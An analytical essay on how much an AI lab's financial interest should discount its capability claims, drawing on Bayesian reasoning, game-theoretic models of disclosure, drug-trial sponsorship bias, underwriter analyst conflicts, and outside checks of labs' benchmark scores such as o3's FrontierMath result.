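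Bondy (2016), in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, points out that listeners often accept an argument's premises on the speaker's word. This is normally sensible, because people are generally truthful when they have nothing to gain. If the speaker has a vested interest, listeners can reasonably doubt the premises, but that interest doesn't show the premises are false. Bondy also doubts that a personal attack can ever weaken the link between premises and conclusion.

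OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra hallucinates less than its predecessor. If the company's figures for both models are right and come from the same fair test, then Astra made fewer false statements on that test. OpenAI's finances are irrelevant to this inference, but they matter in deciding whether to accept the figures, because outsiders can't rerun the test.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explained the difference in terms of probability in his December 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*. He imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks without explaining it. It makes sense to believe the geologist and doubt the boy. Then both present full technical cases that are equally good, and all their references check out. A listener who can follow the arguments now has only slightly more reason to believe the geologist.

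Yudkowsky compares this to a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it is running, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is running, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler. In the language of probability, the sprinkler "screens off" the night. Evidence can screen off an expert's opinion in the same way:

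P(claim is true | evidence, expert's opinion) = P(claim is true | evidence)

An expert believes a claim because of the evidence, so someone who has all the evidence and understands it learns nothing more from the expert's belief. Similarly, if a company's financial interest affects only what it says, that interest becomes irrelevant once a listener has all the evidence.

In practice, listeners never have quite all the evidence. Yudkowsky accepts that an expert's opinion keeps some value, partly because experts are more likely to know about any evidence against their view. The selection version of the profit-motive argument is concerned that a lab with something to sell may know about such evidence and leave it out.

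Most people can't check technical arguments at all, and Goldman's paper is about what they can do instead. He lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree:

- the arguments that the experts give, including how well each answers the other
- whether additional experts agree
- how other experts rate them, including their formal qualifications
- their interests and biases
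- their track records

Goldman thinks an expert's interests are a legitimate guide to whom to trust, and often one of the easier things for a layperson to discover. If a layperson has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and no other basis for choosing between them, they should trust the other more. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Such a large gap is a good reason to ask who paid for a study. It doesn't prove that the companies distorted the results, because they may have chosen to sponsor research on drugs that already looked promising.

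A second expert's agreement supports a claim only if that expert would be more likely to agree with a true claim than with a false one. If a guru's followers believe whatever he says, their agreement adds nothing to his opinion, however many of them there are. Similarly, when news sites repeat a lab's announcement without checking it, readers still have only one source. An evaluator who runs a separate test could have found that the lab was wrong, so a matching result does support the lab's claim.

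Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence, because laypeople can sometimes check them. Few people can calculate when the next eclipse will happen, but anyone in the right place can see whether a prediction of one was correct. Forecasts about AI will become easier to judge in the same way, as long as the forecaster says clearly what should happen and by when.

### A public model, a published proof and an unreleased model

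Suppose a lab claims that a model already on sale can fix a certain kind of software bug. A programmer can give it 20 such bugs and see how many it fixes. If it fixes 18, the lab's plans to sell shares are irrelevant to that result. People who can't program will have to trust the programmer instead of the lab. The broader claim that the model could replace a software engineer would need more evidence.

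Pointing to OpenAI's profit motive is a poor response to Astra's score with the Standard harness, because the ARC Prize Foundation ran that test itself. A critic who attributes the score to OpenAI's need for money has to explain how that need could have affected the foundation's work.

A published proof requires even less trust in the speaker. The claim about triangles that Bulver's mother dismissed when her husband made it is a theorem, and a reader can follow the proof without knowing anything about him. If a lab published a proof that its model had found, mathematicians could check each step, but they would still have to take the lab's word for how many failed attempts came first and how much human help the model had. Similarly, other biologists can check Anthropic's enzyme discovery by testing whether the enzyme system exists, but they depend on Anthropic's account of how much of the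 search Claude did by itself.

The profit-motive argument is much stronger when a lab describes a model that nobody outside can use. The lab chooses the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish, so the public must rely mostly on its honesty and competence. Most people were in this position when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. A lab can reduce the problem without releasing the model by letting outsiders test it privately or by publishing some of its work in a form that others can verify.

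### Do executives' motives affect how dangerous AI is?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that rushing to build superhuman AI would probably kill us all. Some critics reply that AI executives talk about danger to attract investment. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the book's website. They say the executives may want publicity or may want to look responsible to worried researchers and lawmakers, but neither motive bears on what smart machines would do, so readers should examine the arguments about AI instead. They concede that knowing whether executives profit from such talk can help a little in judging how much to trust them.

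This is a good answer to anyone who says that the danger must be imaginary because executives profit from discussing it. But the profit affects how much we learn from an executive's warning. Someone who believes in the danger only because Dario Amodei does should become less confident after learning how much of Anthropic he owns, while someone who has studied the arguments and found them convincing has much less reason to change their mind. The profit motive may also be a reason to worry more, because a company in a hurry to earn revenue may build and test its AI systems less carefully.

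Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on testimony, citing warnings from a Nobel laureate, the most cited living scientist, whistleblowers and hundreds of nervous researchers. Readers can fairly ask Goldman's questions about these people, including whether they reached their views independently. If Anyone Builds It also notes that researchers with no corporate incentives, including Yudkowsky and Soares, were warning about superhuman AI years before today's labs existed. This is strong evidence that the labs did not invent the idea to sell their products, but weaker evidence that the idea is correct.

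Altman's statements about AI risk give readers another reason not to rely on what executives say. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he addressed Congress in 2023, he left that threat out and listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity. If he adjusts his message to his audience, neither statement is a reliable guide to the danger.

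### Who has to provide the evidence?

Critics can accept most of this and still reasonably reply that people can only examine an argument if they can see the evidence, and the labs keep much of it private, including internal tests and unreleased models. In these cases the labs are asking for trust, so people who consider their profit motive aren't ignoring their arguments. Critics can add that the burden of proof should lie with the seller, who has the evidence, profits from being believed and can usually show the evidence more easily than anyone else can recreate it.

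Work on everyday argument supports this reply. Godden and Walton (2007) describe how a plausible argument creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, which objectors must answer. A good critical question removes the presumption. With testimony, the presumption comes from people's ordinary trust in one another, and a financial interest is a good reason to withdraw some of that trust. The critic can therefore say that the lab's word doesn't settle the matter without having to show that the lab lied, and the lab then has to offer something else.

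A lab can meet this burden as Wilma could, by pointing to an independent investigation. It may have good reasons to keep some evidence from the public, such as details of unfixed software flaws, but it can often show that evidence to outsiders in confidence. If it won't do that either, people have good reason to remain doubtful.

Finding someone disinterested may be hard. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what laypeople should do when all the experts may be biased, or when they can't tell which ones are, and suggests that we are often in this situation. Rival labs and some independent critics have something to gain from disputing a claim. Comparing motives may then settle little, and it would be more useful to ask what each of them has allowed others to check.

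The burden-of-proof reply also can't show that a claim is false. Gary Marcus could fairly ask Jensen Huang to back up his announcement of AGI, but Marcus would need evidence and a definition of his own to show that AGI had not arrived.

How much proof to demand depends on what people have to decide. An investor who doubted Anthropic's claims could decline to pay $83 a share and would lose only a possible profit. But a bank that hears that a new model can break into its systems could lose much more by waiting for conclusive proof than by checking its software now. A critic who tells the bank to ignore the warning is also making a claim about what the model can do, and should have evidence for it.

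## How far should a financial interest lower our confidence in a claim?

How much we should discount a claim depends on how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were false. An executive who announces breakthroughs only after seeing good evidence is worth listening to, however many shares they own. If the executive would announce a breakthrough regardless of the evidence, the announcement should not change what we believe. Most speakers fall between these extremes. We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, to calculate how much this difference should affect our confidence.

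### A worked example

Suppose a lab says that its new model can do a week of a software engineer's work without help. Before hearing this, a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the model can. This starting figure is the reader's prior, and in the form of odds it is 3 to 7. To take account of the claim, the reader multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the claim is if it's true than if it's false:

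new odds = prior odds × P(speaker makes the claim | it is true) / P(speaker makes the claim | it is false)

If a reader is 30% confident in a claim, the odds that it is true are 3 to 7. A disinterested speaker might make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 9, so hearing the claim raises the odds to 27 to 7 and the reader's confidence to about 79%. A speaker with a financial interest might also make the claim 90% of the time if it were true, but 60% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, and the reader's confidence rises to about 39%.

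Counting cases gives the same answers. Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 300 are true. The disinterested speaker makes 270 of the true claims and 70 of the false ones, so about four in five of that speaker's claims are true. The interested speaker makes the same 270 true claims and 420 false ones.

If a speaker would make the claim just as often whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and confidence stays at 30%. A motive to exaggerate can therefore make a claim useless as evidence, but it can't by itself make the claim less likely to be true than it was before anyone spoke. A reader who had trusted the speaker and reached 79% should drop to 39% on learning about the financial interest, which is still above the original 30%.

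If a reader starts with 30% confidence in a claim, hearing it should lower that confidence only if the speaker is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true. This can happen with vague claims. A lab whose model has done very well on a hard test will probably publish the score, and a lab with no such score may talk about a new era instead. Suppose labs use vague praise 15% of the time when the model really is that good and 60% of the time when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then a quarter, so hearing the praise should reduce the reader's confidence from 30% to about 10%. A critic who uses this argument needs evidence about how labs choose their words, because the profit motive alone isn't enough to establish these rates.

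An independent test matters far more than the speaker's motive. Suppose an outsider's test gives a positive result for 90% of the models that have the ability and 5% of those that lack it, which is a likelihood ratio of 18. After a positive result, a reader who has heard the interested speaker's claim should be about 92% confident that the model has the ability, and a reader who has heard no claim should be about 89% confident.

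| Speaker | Makes the claim if true | Makes the claim if false | Confidence after the claim | Confidence after the claim and a positive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 90% | 10% | 79% | 99% |
| Interested | 90% | 60% | 39% | 92% |
| Claims it regardless | 90% | 90% | 30% | 89% |
| Claims it more readily if false | 60% | 90% | 22% | 84% |

Confidence ranges from 22% to 79% before the test, depending on who is speaking, but only from 84% to 99% after a positive result. If the result is negative, confidence in the interested speaker's claim should fall to about 6%.

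These figures assume that the lab can't influence the test. If the model's training data included the test questions (known as contamination), a model without the ability might pass much more often. If the false-positive rate were 45% instead of 5%, the interested speaker's audience would be only 56% confident after the same positive result.

### Statements against interest

The same formula explains why people give extra weight to an admission that harms the person who makes it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a serious flaw. The lab that built it would admit the flaw 40% of the time if it existed, but only 2% of the time if it didn't, since companies rarely invent faults in their own products. The likelihood ratio is 20, so an admission should raise confidence that the flaw exists to about 90%. If a rival lab would allege the flaw 90% of the time if it existed and 60% of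 the time if it didn't, its allegation should raise confidence only to about 39%. The admission is better evidence even though a lab whose model has the flaw would admit it less than half the time.

A statement against the speaker's interest is more credible only if it really would hurt the speaker. Anthropic's lawyers had reason to warn investors about catastrophic AI whether the danger was likely or remote, so the likelihood ratio of that warning is close to 1, even though it sounds like a damaging admission. A lab may also admit a small fault to make its larger claims more believable. An action can be the same kind of evidence as an admission if it would be too expensive for someone who didn't believe the claim it supports.

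### How to read selected evidence

Labs usually offer evidence for their claims, and that evidence may be true but carefully chosen. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can't lie but can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If the buyer updates on each true fact without considering how it was selected, the arguer can make him believe almost anything, as long as there are enough facts to choose from.

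Yudkowsky's solution is to consider how the speaker decided what to say. He describes a coin that comes up heads either two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time, with both equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The chance that the coin favours heads now depends on the speaker's method:

- If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever they showed, the chance is 89%.
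- If the speaker looked for any three heads to report, it is about 59%, because even a coin that favours tails gives at least three heads in ten flips about 70% of the time.
- If the speaker always reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance is only 6%.

A launch announcement might report that a model beat its rivals on three benchmarks. If the lab had promised months earlier to publish those three scores, they would be good evidence that the model is better. If it ran 30 benchmarks and published the best three, they would be much weaker evidence, even though every score is accurate. Readers usually don't know how many tests a lab ran, so they can't tell which case applies.

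A speaker's omissions become informative once he has finished. In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky writes that the buyer's confidence should rise with each good point the arguer makes, then drop sharply when he stops, because the buyer now knows there are no more. Someone reading about a new model can likewise lower their confidence if the announcement ends without giving a score on a well-known test.

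Weak evidence from a motivated speaker can count against the speaker's side. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, treats each argument as a data point and assumes that the audience sees only a selection. If an advocate searches for the best arguments and presents a poor one, the audience can reasonably infer that the rest are worse. Likewise, if determined opponents of a lab spend weeks testing its model and find only trivial faults, their complaints are some evidence that the model is good.

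Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument just because someone selected it. People who follow a dispute closely have usually seen the other side's best evidence already, so they have no reason to assume that an opponent is hiding more of it. A sceptic who knows all about Astra's lower score with the Standard harness still has to explain the 99.9%, and can't just call it selected. A newcomer who has heard only from OpenAI has much more reason to be wary.

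Courts deal with selective evidence by hearing two biased sides, each with a motive to produce whatever the other leaves out. Yudkowsky thinks this is almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but many questions have more. The method also requires both sides to have access to the evidence, and a lab's critics can't produce test results they never saw.

### When does talk carry information?

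Economists have studied what a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker whose interests differ from the listener's. Their results depend heavily on whether the speaker can lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into two groups of models. In models of "cheap talk", nobody can check what the speaker says, and lying carries no penalty. In models of verifiable disclosure, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom introduced in separate papers in 1981, the speaker can stay silent but can't lie.

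*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in cheap talk, a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's will not reveal exactly what they know. They may still reveal it roughly, by dividing the possibilities into ranges and saying which one contains the truth. The ranges get wider as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge.

Suppose a model's true ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. An investor wants to estimate it exactly, while the lab wants the estimate to be 10 points too high. If the investor believed any number the lab gave, the lab would add 10 to the true figure. An investor who expected this would subtract 10, so the lab would add more, and the investor would soon learn nothing from exact numbers.

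But the lab can still credibly say whether the ability is above or below 30. An investor who hears "below 30" will guess 15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "above 30" will guess 65. If the true figure is 20, the lab would like the investor to guess 30. It tells the truth because 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, so saying "above 30" would exaggerate more than it wants. The boundary falls at 30 because a lab with a true figure of exactly 30 would like a guess of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65.

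If the lab wanted only 5 extra points, it could credibly report one of three ranges, with boundaries at about 13 and 47. If it wanted 25 or more, its report would carry no information. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, a speaker can reveal everything to a listener who wants the same thing, but can convey nothing to one whose interests are directly opposed.

The lab in this example doesn't want investors to overrate its model by too much. Real labs have some reason to share this concern about products already on sale, but much less when they predict what AI will do in 2035. If a lab wants only the highest possible valuation, it will always choose the most impressive message, and investors should learn nothing from it.

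When labs can prove their claims, the profit motive can lead them to reveal the truth. Suppose five labs have models that score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a test, and each lab can either prove its score or say nothing. If they all stay silent, buyers will assume that each model scores the average, 60, so the labs with 80 and 100 will publish. The remaining labs average only 40, so the lab with 60 publishes too. That lowers the average among the silent labs to 30, so the lab with 40 publishes, and buyers can infer that the last lab scored 20. Because buyers treat silence as a sign of a low score, they learn every score even though no one forces the labs to disclose.

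The worked example at the start has the same feature. The interested speaker fails to make the claim 10% of the time when it is true and 40% when it is false. If that speaker says nothing, the reader's confidence should fall from 30% to about 10%.

#### Why neither model describes AI labs exactly

Buyers can infer the truth from a lab's silence only if they know that the lab has a result to hide. A lab that publishes no score on an obscure benchmark may never have run it. OpenAI's omission of GDPval, its own benchmark, from the Astra launch is more informative, but outsiders still don't know whether it ran the test.

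The disclosure model also assumes that publishing has no downside, that buyers notice what is missing and that they agree on what a good result looks like. But labs sometimes have good reasons to keep results private, and few readers keep track of which of the hundreds of benchmarks a lab has stopped reporting. A lab can therefore publish only the scores it likes, and many people won't interpret the gaps as bad news.

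The cheap-talk model from game theory describes AI labs poorly. It assumes that speakers face no penalty for lying, but labs can be sued for fraud, and their customers can try the models. It also assumes that the listener knows what the speaker wants. Because a lab can both gain and lose by making a model sound powerful, readers can't always be sure whether to adjust its claims up or down.

Real communication usually falls between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. Duke University's slides *Cheap talk models* (2025) give examples from corporate disclosure. The assumption that managers can't lie may be reasonable for an 8-K, the form on which listed US companies report important events, because people can check at least some of the information. It fits earnings forecasts less well, because companies have legal protection for those. Capability claims vary in a similar way. A benchmark score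 for a model on sale is close to verifiable disclosure, and a prediction of superintelligence by 2028 is close to cheap talk. A lab's internal figures fall in between, because an employee could expose false ones.

### How much does sponsorship bias drug trials?

These models don't measure how large the bias is in practice. Medicine has the best evidence on that, because researchers have compared thousands of company-funded studies with studies funded by others.

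Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report results that favoured the sponsor's product (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of the independent studies of a group of drugs had favourable results, we would expect about 64% of the sponsored ones to have favourable results too. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions.

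Sponsored studies looked just as sound as other studies by the standard measures of quality. The reviewers found no difference in how the two groups assigned patients to treatments or followed them up, and sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment). The reviewers concluded that sponsored studies have a bias that standard assessments can't explain. One clue to this bias is that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often than those of other studies did.

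Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways a sponsor can influence a study, including how it frames the question, which results it reports and how it describes them. A checklist of how researchers ran a trial will miss many of these. The article also quotes Lisa Bero, senior author of the review it covers, as saying that the review provided "definitive evidence" of bias, though the review rated its evidence on results as moderate in quality and its evidence on conclusions as low. People with no product to sell can also overstate their findings.

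To apply the 27% figure to the worked example, suppose that a financial interest makes a speaker that much more likely to make the claim overall, and that all of the extra claims are false. The speaker would then make the claim about 23% of the time when it was false, instead of 10%, and the reader's confidence would rise to about 63% instead of 79%. The interested speaker in the example, who leaves the reader 39% confident, makes the claim about twice as often as the disinterested one. By this rough comparison, that speaker is considerably more biased than the average drug company.

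But these averages can't show how much of the gap is bias, because companies may sponsor the more promising drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this problem by examining trials that compared exactly the same psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the only funder of 14 trials that compared it with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding.

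Across the whole sample of antidepressant and antipsychotic trials, Oostrom estimates that a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations on a base of 0.35. It was also 73% more likely to be the most effective drug in the trial. Dosage, length of treatment and the kinds of patients enrolled did not explain the gap. Trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well, and this publication bias accounted for most of the gap. Adding unpublished trials to the data made the gap smaller.

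In 2005 leading medical journals began to publish trial results only if the researchers had registered the trial before starting it. Registration makes it harder to hide a failed trial, because outsiders know that it took place. Oostrom found a significantly smaller sponsorship effect after this change. Attitudes to openness were also changing at the time, so registration may not explain the whole decrease.

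The size of the bias varies between fields. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes a study of research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 interventional studies funded entirely by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 with mixed funding or no industry funding. The evidence from surgery is less consistent. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counts 11 studies of sponsorship in surgical research; five found a link with positive results and six did not.

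### How much does an underwriter's recommendation tell investors?

Underwriters, the banks that sell a company's new shares to the public, also employ analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy. An analyst who criticises a client may cost the bank its next fee. But the underwriter has examined the company more closely than anyone outside it, so its analysts might give better advice. People make a similar case for listening to AI labs, whose staff have used models that nobody else has seen.

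*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) examined 391 companies that went public in the United States in 1990 and 1991. Analysts made 214 recommendations to buy these companies' shares in their first year of trading, and slightly more than half came from the lead underwriter. A year after the recommendation, shares recommended by the underwriter's analysts had on average done 5.3% worse than those of other companies of similar size, while shares recommended by other banks' analysts had done 13.1% better.

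Underwriters also tended to recommend shares that had been falling, while other analysts tended to recommend shares that had been rising. For 12 of the 14 largest banks, recommendations of other banks' new shares did better than recommendations of their own, so the gap wasn't due to some banks having worse analysts.

Investors seem to have discounted underwriters' recommendations, but not by enough. Shares rose by 2.7% on average around an underwriter's recommendation and 4.4% around anyone else's. That difference is only marginally statistically significant, and it is small compared with the gap of 18 percentage points that opened over the following year.

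Once an independent analyst had recommended a share, the underwriter's opinion added very little. Two years after going public, companies recommended only by other banks had outperformed similar companies by 45% on average, and those recommended by both sides had outperformed them by 34%. Companies recommended only by their own underwriter had done 18% worse than similar companies. Similarly, in the worked example, once an independent test was positive, the interested speaker's claim barely changed the reader's confidence.

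The underwriters' analysts may have been sincerely too optimistic, since a company will often choose the bank that thinks most highly of it. Michaely and Womack tried to settle this by asking 26 finance professionals whether the explanation was honest optimism or a conflict of interest. All 13 investment managers blamed the conflict, as did 10 of the 13 investment bankers. The researchers point out that the bankers were making a statement against their own interest, but it is a weak one, because answering a survey carries little risk for a banker and the respondents may have been repeating what they had read in the press.

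An investor can decide how far to trust the recommendations without knowing which explanation is right, because the shares did badly in either case. The same applies to claims from AI labs. People who expect AI to transform the world are probably more likely to work at one, and they may believe everything they say. That would be a defense against an accusation of fraud, but it wouldn't make their optimism more accurate.

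### How do doctors discount sponsored research?

Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, measured how doctors react when they learn who paid for a study. They showed doctors summaries of high-, medium- and low-quality trials of three made-up drugs. They randomly varied whether a summary listed the funder as a drug company, listed it as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government agency, or gave no funding source.

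The doctors rightly trusted rigorous trials more than sloppy ones. They also trusted a trial less if a drug company had paid for it, and Medical Xpress (2012) quotes Kesselheim as saying that this discount was similar for good and bad trials. Some discount is reasonable even for a trial with perfect methods. Careful methods should leave a sponsor less room to distort a trial's result, but doctors who read that trial still can't see whether the company ran others and left them unpublished. Oostrom's findings suggest that unpublished trials account for most of the bias, at least for psychiatric drugs.

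Discounting a claim too heavily because of who funded it also does harm. Industry pays for about 70% of clinical trials, by one estimate that Oostrom cites, so doctors who ignored company-funded research would lose most of the evidence from trials, and their patients would miss out on drugs that work.

The experiment may overstate how sceptical doctors are in practice. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s blog, notes that the 269 participants knew that the trials were fictional and that the researchers were studying the effect of funding disclosures. They may therefore have tried harder to look sceptical. A later experiment with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence that such disclosures greatly affected their confidence in a trial's conclusions.

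### Does the evidence apply to AI?

The medical evidence suggests that readers should worry more about missing results than about false ones. AI labs could also use the remedy that seems to have helped in medicine. Before training ends, a lab could say which benchmarks it will report and how many attempts it will count, and then publish those results whatever they are.

But we shouldn't use the 27% or 49% figures as a discount for AI labs. Drug trials measure agreed outcomes and are overseen by a regulator, whereas AI benchmarks change from year to year and a lab can choose its own harness, so labs have more freedom than drug companies to make their results look good. However, repeating a drug trial can take years and cost millions of dollars, while an outsider can often rerun a benchmark within days of a model's release. Labs therefore have more to fear from publishing an inflated score,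 and readers can use the measured gap between a lab's score and an outsider's instead of guessing at a discount.

Oostrom's comparison also needs several trials of the same drugs under different sponsors. When a lab describes a model it hasn't released, there may be no disinterested results. Michaely and Womack's evidence is more relevant here because their analysts, like the lab, knew more than the public and had a reason to be positive. The analysts' superior knowledge didn't make up for their conflict of interest. But this evidence concerns share prices in the early 1990s, and whether a model can write software is a more definite question than whether a young company is a good investment.

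We can't use medicine or finance to work out how much to lower our confidence in a forecast that AGI will arrive within a couple of years. A drug company makes claims about patients who have already taken its product, and investors know within a year or two how a recommendation turned out. To estimate how often AI executives make such forecasts when the forecasts are false, we would have to compare their earlier forecasts with what happened.

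## Do the labs' test results hold up when outsiders check them?

Outsiders who rerun a lab's tests on a model that is already on sale usually get about the same score as the lab did. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks, checked this with GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. For the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, it compared the developer's published score with the score from its own runs. The models were all released between 2023 and 2025.

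| Model | Developer | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
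| Mistral Large | Mistral | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed.

The standard errors of Epoch's own scores ranged from 2 to 3.2 percentage points, and none of the differences was larger than one standard error. By the usual standard, a difference has to be almost twice the standard error before chance becomes a poor explanation. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

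This method could miss a small exaggeration. Six of the seven developers other than Mistral reported a higher score than Epoch measured, and the average gap across the seven was 1.1 points. If each developer's score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch's, at least six of the seven would be above it about 6% of the time. Epoch's margins are also probably too wide, because much of a two- or three-point margin comes from which 198 questions happen to be on the test, and both sides used the same questions. The labs may therefore have inflated their scores slightly, but a point or so on this test wouldn't change many people's view of a model.

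The comparison leaves out a known exception because Epoch included only one model from each developer. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, but Epoch AI's 16 runs of the test averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. The gap is more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Epoch believes that the two sides used different settings, but it couldn't identify the difference because testers often don't publish their prompt or their temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are). Anthropic may have measured its 65% honestly, but customers had no instructions for getting the same performance.

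Labs have since replaced all of these models, and multiple-choice questions are about the easiest kind of test to repeat. The results are reassuring only about exact scores on public tests for models that anyone can use.

### Why did o3's score fall from 25% to 10%?

OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of a published score that customers could not get from the product. In December 2024, before the model was on sale, OpenAI said that it could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch had introduced a month earlier. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying that every other model on offer scored below 2%. Chen added that o3 had reached its score in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a lot of computing power on each answer.

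OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch tested it and, on 18 April, published a score of about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Two of OpenAI's smaller models, o4-mini and o3-mini, scored higher on the same test.

Epoch and OpenAI tested different models under the name o3, and they used different problems. Epoch used 290 problems from a newer version of FrontierMath, while OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180. Wenda Zhou, who worked on o3, said that OpenAI had tuned the model since its own test to be cheaper and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. OpenAI also confirmed to the ARC Prize Foundation that the released o3 was a different model from the preview and that customers could not buy as much computing power per answer as the preview had used.

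ARC Prize itself tested both the preview of OpenAI's o3 and the released model. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the preview scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's first benchmark, with limited computing power and 88% with the limits lifted. The released o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium one. Less computing power may explain part of the drop. Training may explain another part, since OpenAI said that it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and had not trained the released model on it directly.

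The released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 tasks at its high setting and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept this figure off its leaderboard because the tasks that finished first tended to be the easier ones. If a lab had published the 82% without saying how many tasks the model failed to finish, the figure would have been accurate but very misleading.

OpenAI had clearly built a powerful model by December 2024, because ARC Prize saw its results. But no outsider tested the preview on FrontierMath, so the 25% score has never been independently checked. Epoch's 10% doesn't refute it, since Epoch measured something else. BusinessGhana notes that OpenAI's own December results also included a lower figure, which roughly matched what Epoch later found. OpenAI put the higher figure in its announcement. "Over 25%" may well have been right about what AI could do at great expense, but anyone who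 took it as a forecast of the product expected two and a half times what Epoch measured.

The dispute does not affect what AI can do now. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*).

### OpenAI paid for the test

The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had also funded FrontierMath, and that this funding became public only when the company announced o3's score. More than 60 mathematicians had written the problems, and many of them didn't know who was paying.

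Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing, for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement and got it shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch didn't explain that OpenAI could see the answers. Its contract allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and Epoch admits that it should have done so more systematically.

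Only a verbal agreement prevented OpenAI from training its models on the FrontierMath problems. In a discussion under the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's side argued that labs benefit greatly from tests their models have never seen. This is reasonable because a lab that contaminates its own test can no longer tell whether its models are improving. The argument applies less well to a score the lab is about to announce in a livestream. A commenter told Epoch to get the agreement in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse.

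The secrecy was a serious failing, and it gave OpenAI an opportunity to cheat. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that behaviour like this "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". But nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated, and Epoch's later test is some evidence that it did not, at least with the model it sold. If OpenAI had trained the released o3 on the solutions, a score of 10% would be very strange. Epoch also published that score even though OpenAI was paying it for further work on the benchmark. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) now includes a note about OpenAI's funding and access beside the results, information readers needed in December 2024.

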